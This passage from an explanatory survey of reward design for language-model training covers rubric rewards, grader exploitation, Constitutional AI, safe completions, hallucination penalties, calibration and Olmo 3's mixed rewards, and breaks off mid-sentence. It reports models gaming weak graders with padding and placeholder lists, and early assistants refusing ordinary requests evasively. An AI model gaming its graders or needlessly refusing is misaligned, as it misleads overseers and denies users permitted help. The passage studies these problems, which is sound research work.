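*Eat Your Precision* (2026), by a different research group, reports the same reversal. A model trained on ordinary rubric rewards beat its own starting model in only 10.6% of comparisons on RubricHub's medical prompts and 22.1% on HealthBench. On HealthBench prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues' model also declined, but much less, by 0.24 points overall. They point out that HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to penalties, but those rubrics weren't used in the training or in these ratings, so the smaller decline probably has more to do with the questions.

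### How far to trust the reference graders

All of these results depend on models judging other models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the reference graders against about 3,200 verdicts from medical experts and a similar number from scientists. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies met and unmet criteria. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, the three reference graders scored 79.7 to 80.9, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2.

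The strong training grader was therefore about as good as the three reference graders used to check it. When they disagree, there is no particular reason to trust the reference graders more, and some of the 15–21% exploitation rate may come from their mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because a credit counts as exploitation only if all three reference graders reject it. But each of the three agreed with the other two on 95–97% of criteria, so they probably share many mistakes, few of which this requirement would remove. The rise under GPT-4o-mini is more convincing, because that grader matched the experts less well and a constant bias in the reference graders wouldn't make the rate climb.

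The comparison without rubrics has another weakness. Its instructions told the graders to rate conciseness among other qualities, pay special attention to factual errors, and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but part of the preference for the starting model came from these instructions. The researchers didn't ask physicians which answers they would prefer, and a physician might forgive a lot of padding for one important warning. The researchers also trained only one model per setting.

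Even with these doubts, earlier results that used GPT-4o-mini for both training and testing, as Gunjal and colleagues did on HealthBench, remain questionable. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 600 steps with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then had two models grade its answers to hard HealthBench questions. GPT-4o-mini marked 87.7% of the criteria as met, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 48.7%. A model trained on one grader's scores can therefore score far higher with that grader than with another.

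This casts the most doubt on Gunjal and colleagues' comparison with SFT, the one method that didn't train on the grader's verdicts. The differences of one to three points between kinds of rubric are also hard to interpret, since some rubrics may be easier to exploit. The improvement on GPQA doesn't have this problem, because GPQA has an answer key. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-grader run still improved by 6 points when GPT-4.1 did the grading, so Gunjal and colleagues' models most likely did meet more of the HealthBench criteria, though by less than the scores suggest. We don't know whether a patient would have preferred the answers.

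### Better graders and earlier stopping

The most direct remedy is a better training grader. Using GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in science, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without a rubric. Better graders can also be too expensive to use throughout training. Yang and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so they could afford it for occasional tests but not for grading every response.

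A developer who has to use a weak grader could at least stop before the answers get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no grader, the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric C, sample responses y, and measure how much less probable each response would have been without the rubric. With T for the number of tokens in the response, the gap is

Δ = average of (1/T) × [ log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, C) ]

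The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when given the rubric. Those answers are hard to match, since even the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical prompts when given the rubric, about twice what any of the weak-grader checkpoints scored without it.

The gap followed the reference graders' scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. Under the weak grader, it peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the reference score's peak, while GPT-4o-mini's score showed no point at which to stop. Stopping at the peak would have helped only modestly, since training the three sizes of medical model to the end lowered the reference score by less than two points. The gap also doesn't measure anything the rubric omits. Under the strong grader, it kept improving until the end of training,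 even though the resulting model lost to its starting point on 78.4% of medical prompts.

### Dropping criteria at random

If every training step uses the same criteria, a policy can learn one trick that they always reward, such as opening every answer with a tidy list. To make this harder, Yang and colleagues drop a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every step. They score all responses to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them.

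Suppose response A beats the group average by meeting one criterion worth 4 points, and response B beats it by meeting four criteria worth 1 point each. If training independently drops each criterion half the time, both keep an average lead of 2 points. A's lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while B's has a standard deviation of 1. Noisy rewards slow learning, so dropout should slow the learning of a trick that meets one criterion more than it slows a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation.

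They trained with GPT-4o-mini and tested with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Test | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | none | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |
| Medicine | none | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | about 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best point would have given a much better model than continuing with dropout. Late in the ordinary run, every response reached the length limit, and the responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

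The medical gains may be partly due to chance. Yang and colleagues report that a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 23.2% to 26.2%, but the dropout run averaged 23.1% when they repeated it. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

Random dropout works less well when several criteria repeat the same requirement. If three criteria repeat it and training drops each with a probability of 50%, all three disappear only one time in eight. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, so the requirement disappears half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than random dropout. But the 2.8 comes from the same 4-billion-parameter medical model, where random dropout scored about a point higher in an earlier pair of runs.

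### Repairing the rubric

A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one model write a bad answer that still gets full marks. For a question about the capital of France, the answer might name Paris but place it in Asia, which would pass a rubric that checks only the city. A second model confirms that the fault is serious, and a third revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

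On nine sets of answer pairs, rubrics from this process identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing out a bad answer. After GRPO training of three small models, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some margins were tiny.

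These training results also limit how far Mahmoud and colleagues' finding applies, because they show that rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. When GPT-4.1 compared general chat answers without a rubric, correcting for length, every model trained on rubrics did better than its starting model, even when the rubrics were written in one go. The findings may differ because training here was shorter, on 2,000 prompts, or because the rubrics were shorter. RubricArmor averaged fewer than five criteria per rubric on one test set, compared with about 30 in RubricHub's medical rubrics.

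Attacks before training expose only the faults that the attacking model manages to exploit, so other researchers revise rubrics while the policy trains. *DR Tulu* (2025) does this for a model that searches for information and writes research reports. According to Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics, it keeps adding negative rules for tricks that appear during training. In every training step, *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates the model that writes the rubrics, so that the criteria get finer as the policy improves. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) does so only when the responses in many groups keep getting nearly identical rewards, which would leave GRPO with nothing to learn from.

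A person or a program has to notice a trick before a developer can add a rule against it. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs and compares early responses with late ones. It detected the exploitation in all six CHERRL runs, and its estimate of when the exploitation began was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined one step at a time failed to detect it in three of the runs. Changing the rubric during training also makes scores from different stages hard to compare, so a developer still needs a fixed test with a different grader.

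Unlike these methods, the FORK reward in *Eat Your Precision* directly penalises padding. It rewards coverage of the rubric but also requires each part of a response to be necessary and factually correct. Coverage stayed about the same and responses became shorter, while the trained model's win rate against its starting model rose from 10.6% to 68.0% on the medical prompts and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench. This gain is much larger than dropout's, but FORK still depends on a grader that can recognise false statements.

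*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the collapse to adding up the criteria, which lets a response make up for a missing decision with extra material, as answer A did in the chest-pain example. With the wording of the criteria fixed, changing only how the verdicts were combined shifted the collapse in medicine and dialogue, and partly in science. Changing the grader, the weights or the KL penalty did not. This is hard to reconcile with Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that a stronger grader more than halved the decline in quality, and the disagreement matters to a developer who can make only one fix.

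## Rewards for caution: written principles, refusals and admitted uncertainty

A rubric that mostly rewards a response for including certain content does little to teach a model to decline a request or admit that it doesn't know. Human comparisons, however, can make a model too cautious. When Anthropic trained an early assistant on crowd workers' judgements, the workers rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The assistant learned to avoid controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. A program can't easily score refusals either, because there is no answer key for how a model should decline.

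Developers have therefore tried writing down what careful behaviour looks like and having a model apply the text.

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harmfulness with about ten written principles. The researchers started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it tended to comply with harmful requests. In their example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app invented for the example. The researchers then ask the model to find anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it replies that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When asked to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, the model advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble.

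The process repeats several times, each time with a randomly chosen principle. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the original requests and final revisions, without the critiques, so that it would give the revised kind of answer straight away. This also prepares the model for reinforcement learning, which can only reward a good refusal if the model sometimes writes one.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful request. Another model was given the pair as a multiple-choice question, together with one principle, and picked the better response. These choices replaced human judgements only on harm, so the researchers trained a reward model on both the choices and human comparisons of helpfulness. They then ran reinforcement learning as usual. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

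Bai and colleagues tested whether a model from 2022 could judge harm well enough, using 438 pairs of responses for which they had chosen the better one. The largest models, with 52 billion parameters, came close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and they did considerably better when they reasoned before answering.

Crowd workers preferred the final assistant to assistants trained on human labels for harm. But the comparison favoured the final assistant, because the researchers told these workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, while the older labels had rewarded evasiveness. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the new standard rather than from replacing people with a model. Collecting new human labels under the new instructions would have made the comparison fairer.

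The method has a clearer advantage when a developer wants to change the standard. The developer can edit a few sentences in the principles and run the training again, whereas RLHF can require collecting tens of thousands of new comparisons. People can also read ten principles and object to one, but nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and work out what they jointly reward. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way and think a wider group should help write future ones.

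### Rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment

OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which Mu and others published in 2024, break a safety policy into small clauses. For a request that the model should refuse, the clauses might require a short apology and forbid judgemental language. A grader model checks the response against each clause, and training adds the weighted results to the helpfulness score from an ordinary reward model. The method is similar to a rubric reward, except that one list of clauses covers a whole class of requests.

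A model trained this way is never given the policy and has to infer the rules from scores, much as it would from human comparisons. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI also introduced in 2024 and used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, teaches the model the text of the policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The developer puts the relevant policy in front of a user's request and instructs a reasoning model to consult it before answering. A model grader that also has the policy filters out unsafe answers. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, with the policy removed from the prompt.

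The example reasoning still refers to the policy after the policy text is removed. To reproduce that reasoning, the model has to learn what the policy contains and when it applies. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for complying or refusing correctly.

### Two documents in current use

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data: material that helps Claude learn and understand the document, conversations in which the document might matter, responses that fit the document's values, and rankings of possible responses. The rankings serve the same purpose as the model-made comparisons of 2022. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the constitution is also part of the training data.

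Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on explanation than on fixed rules, though it keeps some absolute limits, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude to read and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave, so any other training should be consistent with it. It covers the general-access Claude models, but some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit it.

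OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the document to an interface that describes the behaviour the company wants but not how training produces it. The company does train its models towards the document. Yuan and colleagues describe the safety part more concretely. Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and the graders use that category's specification.

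OpenAI (2025) gives each instruction one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user or guideline. Instructions at a higher level override those at a lower one. A user's request for an insulting joke about themselves overrides a low-level default against abuse, but nobody in a conversation can override the root-level rule against helping with a bomb.

The latest version dates from 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises. OpenAI also removed outdated guidance written for models that predate reasoning models, including a rule to show their work before answering a hard calculation. Newer models have learned to do this through reinforcement learning.

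Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach the opposite, and can't cover every situation users create. A model may also give the right response in training for the wrong reason, and then behave differently elsewhere. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released test scenarios based on the Model Spec to look for such gaps. OpenAI believes the results show real improvement from older models to newer ones, though it says a small part of the difference comes from testing older models against more recent policies.

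### Refusing too much or too little

A model that can only answer fully or refuse will make mistakes of both kinds. It will give some people harmful help and turn away others who had good reasons to ask. Let q be the probability that a full answer to a request would cause harm, and suppose that harm is c times as bad as a needless refusal. Answering then has an expected cost of q × c, and refusing costs 1 − q, so the model should refuse when

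q > 1 / (1 + c)

If a developer considers harmful help 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, the model should refuse whenever the chance that a request is harmful is above 1%. Just above that threshold, about 99 of every 100 refusals are needless. For dangerous biology, that ratio may be far higher, making the threshold so low that the model would have to refuse almost any question about viruses.

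Better judgement of users' intentions would help, but a prompt often doesn't reveal them. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two prompts that requested the same technical figures for setting off fireworks material from a distance. It gave a detailed answer to the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the other, which asked more bluntly how to do it. Someone with bad intentions could therefore get the figures by rewording the question, and o3 would refuse a fireworks technician who worded it carelessly.

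### Rewarding a safe and useful answer

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the response instead of the decision to refuse. One model grader gives it a safety score s between 0 and 1, with lower scores for more serious violations of the policy. Another gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s

A response can help by doing what the user asked, or by explaining why the model won't and suggesting a safe, useful alternative. The scores in this table are invented and apply to a request that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

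| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with a reason and useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General explanation without operational detail | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| The same explanation with some borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The bare refusal earns little, so training encourages the model to find something safe to offer. But the answer in the last row scores highest, because multiplying the scores rules out serious violations yet allows a mild one if it makes the answer useful enough. Whether that is a flaw depends on how carefully the grader scores borderline content.

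Under OpenAI's revised policy, the test is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a model may give a broad overview of the methods car thieves use. The user's intent still matters to some extent. If the user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should decline to give even general information that it would give to someone else.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, varying only the safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. They sampled four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, and a reasoning model graded the responses.

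In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on prompts with unclear intent and kept it about the same on clearly benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and unclear prompts, and by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4 on malicious ones. That last increase is less impressive than it looks, because a model can raise its score from 1 to 2 by adding some safety education to a bare refusal.

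Human reviewers' judgements are better evidence. Three to five people who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Training | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair | safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | refusals | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | safe completions | 90% | 56% |

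The last column doesn't add up to 100% within a pair because reviewers could call a tie. In the controlled pair, the share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe, the lowest rating, fell by a third.

The remaining failures also tended to be milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, but Yuan and colleagues think most of the additional failures were minor, which is roughly what one would expect from a reward that accepts a small violation in exchange for a more useful answer.

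OpenAI was testing its own models, but the controlled experiment is good evidence that refusing outright was often the worse option. OpenAI added safe completion to the Model Spec as its standard refusal style in September 2025. In March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce unnecessary dead ends and caveats, but did not publish refusal rates in the release note. Researchers have also tried to improve refusals without changing which requests a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers the model towards explaining its refusal and offering constructive alternatives.

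If graders reward alternatives, a policy could learn to attach a generic list of them to every refusal, as models trained on rubrics learned to pad their answers. A fireworks technician, for example, doesn't gain much from a generic suggestion to read the manufacturer's manual. Whether policies learn to do this remains largely untested.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

A model can also cause harm by confidently making up an answer to an innocent question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual way of scoring models encourages this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p on average and saying "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing never scores worse.

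A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 people it knows nothing about will get about three right and 997 wrong. If it instead says each time that it doesn't know, it makes no false statements but scores lower on accuracy.

The same scoring directly affects training. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a hard question: one lucky correct guess, five wrong guesses and two admissions of ignorance. If the correct guess earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven responses get −0.38 each. Training therefore discourages admitting ignorance as much as guessing wrong.

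Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for wrong answers. With +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong answer, the expected reward for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3) = 4p − 3

The expected score from answering is positive only when p is above 75%. A model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average by answering, and one with an 80% chance gains 0.2. For any other threshold t, the penalty for a wrong answer should be t / (1 − t), which is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%.

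With the −3 penalty, the eight samples from before have an average reward of −1.75. The two admissions now get an advantage of +1.07, and the wrong guesses get −0.76. The lucky guess still gets the highest advantage, +1.68, but guesses like these lose 2.3 points on average, so training makes them rarer over many batches.

No single confidence threshold suits every question. People may welcome a guess about the origin of a nickname but want near certainty about a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest stating the threshold in the instructions, so that a model can learn to adjust how readily it answers. They would also change how existing benchmarks are scored, because adding only a separate test for made-up facts would leave developers who compete on accuracy with a reason to reward guesses.

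A penalty could also teach a model to give up too soon. If it solves a type of problem 20% of the time at first, each attempt earns −2.2 on average. Training may then push it towards "I don't know" before it has sampled enough correct solutions to learn from. Building the ability with ordinary rewards first and adding the penalty later would probably be safer.

### How training changes a model's confidence

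A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups with similar confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in group b) × | accuracy in b − average confidence in b |

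Pretraining favours good calibration, at least for the probabilities a model gives to its answers. Suppose a model can't tell apart the questions in a large set, and answer A is correct for 60% of them and answer B for the other 40%. If the model gives A a probability of q and B the remaining 1 − q, its average loss is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6.

Now train the same model with a verifiable reward of 1 or 0. Its average reward is

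0.6 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2 × q

The expected reward is highest at q = 1, so after enough training the model always answers A, with complete confidence, and is still right only 60% of the time. A KL penalty weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. At β = 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55, and gives A a probability of nearly 99%. This happens even when the checker grades every answer correctly, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right.

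RLHF can distort confidence in the same way, and the reward model may also reflect raters' preference for a confident tone. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on two small models, using PPO and an existing public reward model. The table gives the ECE in percentage points on two sets of arithmetic problems. The last column shows results for the paper's own method, which needs no human labels.

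| Model | Test | Before | After RLHF | After self-feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MultiArith | 20.8 | 23.2 | 18.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | 42.9 | 51.2 | 41.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MultiArith | 7.4 | 12.7 | 7.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 12.2 | 17.8 | 12.5 |

RLHF made calibration worse in all four cases. It also lowered accuracy, which can raise the ECE even if confidence stays the same. On GSM8K, Qwen's accuracy fell by 6.9 points and its ECE rose by 8.4, so the drop in accuracy could explain most of that change. But on MultiArith, Gemma's accuracy fell by only 0.3 points while its ECE rose by 5.3, so its confidence probably changed.

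### Rewarding calibrated confidence

The self-feedback method ranks ten responses to a question by the model's own confidence in each final answer. It measures confidence as the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. If the model gives the most likely token a probability of 0.90 and the second most likely 0.05, the gap is 0.85. The researchers trained a reward model to prefer the more confident responses, then optimised the policy against it with PPO.

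The method tries to reduce overconfidence by rewarding confidence, which seems odd. It relies on the fact that reasoning that leads to a confident answer is more often sound, and this sometimes works. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Phi-2, an older Microsoft model, improved from 54.5% to 61.1% accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 25.1 to 19.6. On ARC Easy, a set of elementary science questions, Gemma's ECE fell from 16.1 to 5.1, while training on the same rankings with DPO raised it to 18.8.

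The arithmetic results are too weak to fully support Van Niekerk and colleagues' claim that the method restores good calibration. Gemma's calibration became slightly worse on both tests. Qwen's ECE on GSM8K fell by less than one point and stayed above 40. The reward doesn't compare the model's confidence with the truth, so the method can't correct a model that is consistently confident in the wrong answer.

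A reward that uses an answer key can make that comparison. Suppose the model states its confidence q along with its answer. One might simply pay it q for a right answer and charge it q for a wrong one. The expected reward is then q × (2p − 1), which is highest at q = 1 for any p above 50%, so the model learns to claim certainty. Squaring the error fixes this. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let the reward be

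r = z − (q − z)²

If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, a model that claims certainty earns 0.20 on average, while one that states 60% earns 0.36. No other stated confidence earns more, because the expected penalty is smallest when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p. The expected reward is then p², so the model still gains by getting more answers right.

Damani, Puri and colleagues trained models with this reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They report that training on correctness alone often worsens calibration, and that adding the penalty substantially improved calibration without lowering accuracy. The method also keeps the model attempting hard questions, since it can answer and say it is unsure. An answer like "probably 1971, but I'm not certain" is often more useful to a user than no answer.

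Both this reward and the −3 penalty need an answer key. A model can learn from them how often it is right on trivia or mathematics, but it is much less certain whether that carries over to a legal opinion. OpenAI lists communicating uncertainty well among the skills it doesn't expect explicit rules to capture fully.

### What written principles can't settle

Even clear principles can conflict. Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, the model should default to inaction when two root-level rules collide. This is sensible when the action is deleting files or sending money, but it works less well when a parent asks how many tablets of a painkiller would be dangerous for a child. The answer could prevent a poisoning or help someone cause one, and declining could also do harm. No general rule determines how to weigh those outcomes when the user's situation is unknown.

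Vague terms cause a different problem, because people can agree on the wording but disagree about how it applies to hard cases. One reader may think an overview of car theft "materially lowers the barrier" to stealing a car, while another finds it harmless. OpenAI tries to limit such disagreement by adding paired examples of good and bad responses near a boundary. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first requiring an ethical justification. Each example settles only cases that resemble it. Prohibitions such as "do not assist with wrongdoing" also need interpreting, although Cheng hoped prohibitions would be easier to apply than preferences.

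Choosing between reasonable interpretations often depends on values, so a more intelligent model won't necessarily settle the matter. OpenAI gives this as a reason for keeping a detailed public document that people can dispute and revise. A bare instruction to be helpful and safe would leave the decision to the model, or to whichever grader scored it in training.

The grader may also have the same blind spots as the model it trains. Suppose neither has learned that two cleaning products produce a poisonous gas when mixed. If the model recommends mixing them, its critique of its own answer will miss the danger, and the grader will give the answer full marks for safety. More principles against harming people wouldn't help, because neither model would recognise the harm. If the two models each miss 10% of dangers, only 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but the full 10% do when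 they miss the same ones.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its contributors, and Anthropic also uses Claude to write training data from the document and to rank responses. If Claude misreads a passage, the same misreading could enter both the examples and the rankings. Bai and colleagues (2022) recognised a version of this risk when they wrote that AI supervision can scale only if the supervisor keeps pace with the model it supervises and stays aligned with people's goals.

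Developers can use graders from other companies to look for shared errors, but the three that Mahmoud and colleagues used for rubrics agreed so often that they probably shared many errors. Human reviewers offer a more independent check. In OpenAI's test of safe completions, they judged harm without seeing the policy. Human reviewers would probably recognise the poisonous gas, but a reviewer without training in biology might miss the one dangerous detail in a long answer about viruses.

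## Combining several rewards in one training run

A chat assistant has to solve equations, write working code, hold a conversation and decline some requests. No single reward covers all of that, so developers combine several. Commercial developers usually keep the details private, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for Olmo 3, so outsiders can follow its training from the base model to the finished assistant.

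### Olmo 3 from start to finish

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Think version reasons at length before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly. The larger Think model went through three stages:

| Stage | Amount of data | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.25 million examples | mostly two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 |
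| DPO | 200,000 pairs | Qwen3-32B (preferred) and Qwen3-0.6B (rejected) |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | Olmo's own samples |

Most of the SFT prompts came from public collections. A third of the examples came from one set of mathematics problems, with up to 16 different solutions per problem. Another 30% were code, and less than 4% were ordinary conversations. To choose the mixture, the researchers added one category at a time to a small base set and trained a model on each combination. Nearly every category improved results on some benchmark, so they kept part of each.

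In each DPO pair, the researchers preferred the response from a 32-billion-parameter model to the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They assumed that the larger model reasons better and did not compare the responses. When they continued SFT on the preferred responses alone, a 7-billion-parameter model's average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5, but DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. They suspect that the preferred responses were no better than the ones Olmo had already imitated, but that the model could still learn from the contrast with a much worse response.

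In the last stage, the kind of prompt determined the reward:

| Kind of prompt | Number | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30,186 | 1 if the answer matches the reference, otherwise 0 |
| Precise instructions | 30,186 | 1 if the response meets every constraint, otherwise 0 |
| Code | 23,110 | based on the tests passed, with or without partial credit |
| General chat | 21,387 | a score from 0 to 1 by Qwen3-32B, which sees a reference answer if there is one |

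The training program used a version of GRPO without a KL penalty. The released model trained for 750 steps, and the researchers later continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. These are the 32-billion-parameter model's scores:

| Test | SFT | DPO | 750 steps | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
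| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, judged by a model) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved instruction-following but undid the whole gain in chat quality from DPO, even though a fifth of the prompts were chat prompts with their own reward. Chat quality, as measured by AlpacaEval, fell by more than nine points. AlpacaEval is one of the noisier tests, but that drop is too large to be noise.

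The size of the rewards may be part of the reason. Like Dr. GRPO, Olmo's version doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the answers to a mathematics problem are right, the right ones get an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. If a grader gives half the answers to a chat prompt 0.8 and the other half 0.7, the advantages are only +0.05 and −0.05, so the mathematics answers get ten times as much weight in the update. Dividing by the standard deviation would make the weights equal but would also magnify the grader's random errors. Ettinger and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

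Leaving chat out would probably have been worse. When the researchers trained only on precise instructions, instruction-following improved but AlpacaEval scores fell. Training on the mixture improved instruction-following about as much and kept chat quality high. The mixed run reached lower training rewards in each domain than runs on that domain alone, yet did as well or better on benchmarks. The researchers think mixing limits over-optimisation. A simpler explanation for the lower rewards is that each domain gets fewer updates in a shared run.

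### Routing, adding and merging

Choosing the reward by prompt type, as Olmo 3 does, is common. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes program checks for logic and code, a model-based checker for science, and a rubric for research reports. For open-ended requests, a grader compares each response with a fixed reference response and penalises excessive length. Because a proof is scored with only one reward, the developer doesn't have to decide how to weigh correctness against politeness, but the proof also gets no credit for being readable.

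A weighted sum gives each response several scores at once. For a model that writes research reports, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses

R = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

As in the chest-pain example, points for lesser qualities can make up for a serious failure. A report that scores only 0.2 on the rubric still gets a combined reward of 0.6 if it earns full marks on everything else.

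Developers can also combine preference signals before training by mixing comparisons from different sources. For Olmo's Instruct model, the researchers used response pairs from a strong and a weak model as well as pairs judged by GPT-4.1. Training on either kind alone gave an average score of about 57.5 across nine benchmarks, and training on both gave 60.4. Roughly two-thirds of that improvement came from a single reasoning benchmark, so the evidence for mixing is weaker than it appears from the average.

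Another option is to apply the rewards one after another. The risk is that a later stage damages what an earlier one taught, as happened to Olmo's chat scores. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, describes the same problem and adds a final stage to repair it. Saved models from the earlier stages become teachers. The current model writes a response, and each token gets the advantage

A = log( teacher's probability / current model's probability )

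If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the current model gives it 0.2, the advantage is log 3, or about +1.1, so training makes the token more likely. Zhao and colleagues call this role of distillation "consolidation" because it preserves behaviour across stages rather than adding new behaviour.

GLM-5's training stage for general requests combines three kinds of reward: rules, reward models and model graders. Its developers consider rules precise but limited to what a rule can express. They find reward models efficient to run and consistent but easy to exploit, and model graders harder to exploit but noisier. They hope each will make up for the others' weaknesses, which works only where the weaknesses differ. If the reward model and the grader both score long answers too highly, adding their scores strengthens the bias.

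DeepSeek has gone further and stopped training one model on a mixture of rewards. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning. Programs score the tasks that are easy to check, and a model grader with rubrics scores the rest. More than ten specialists then teach a single model, which minimises

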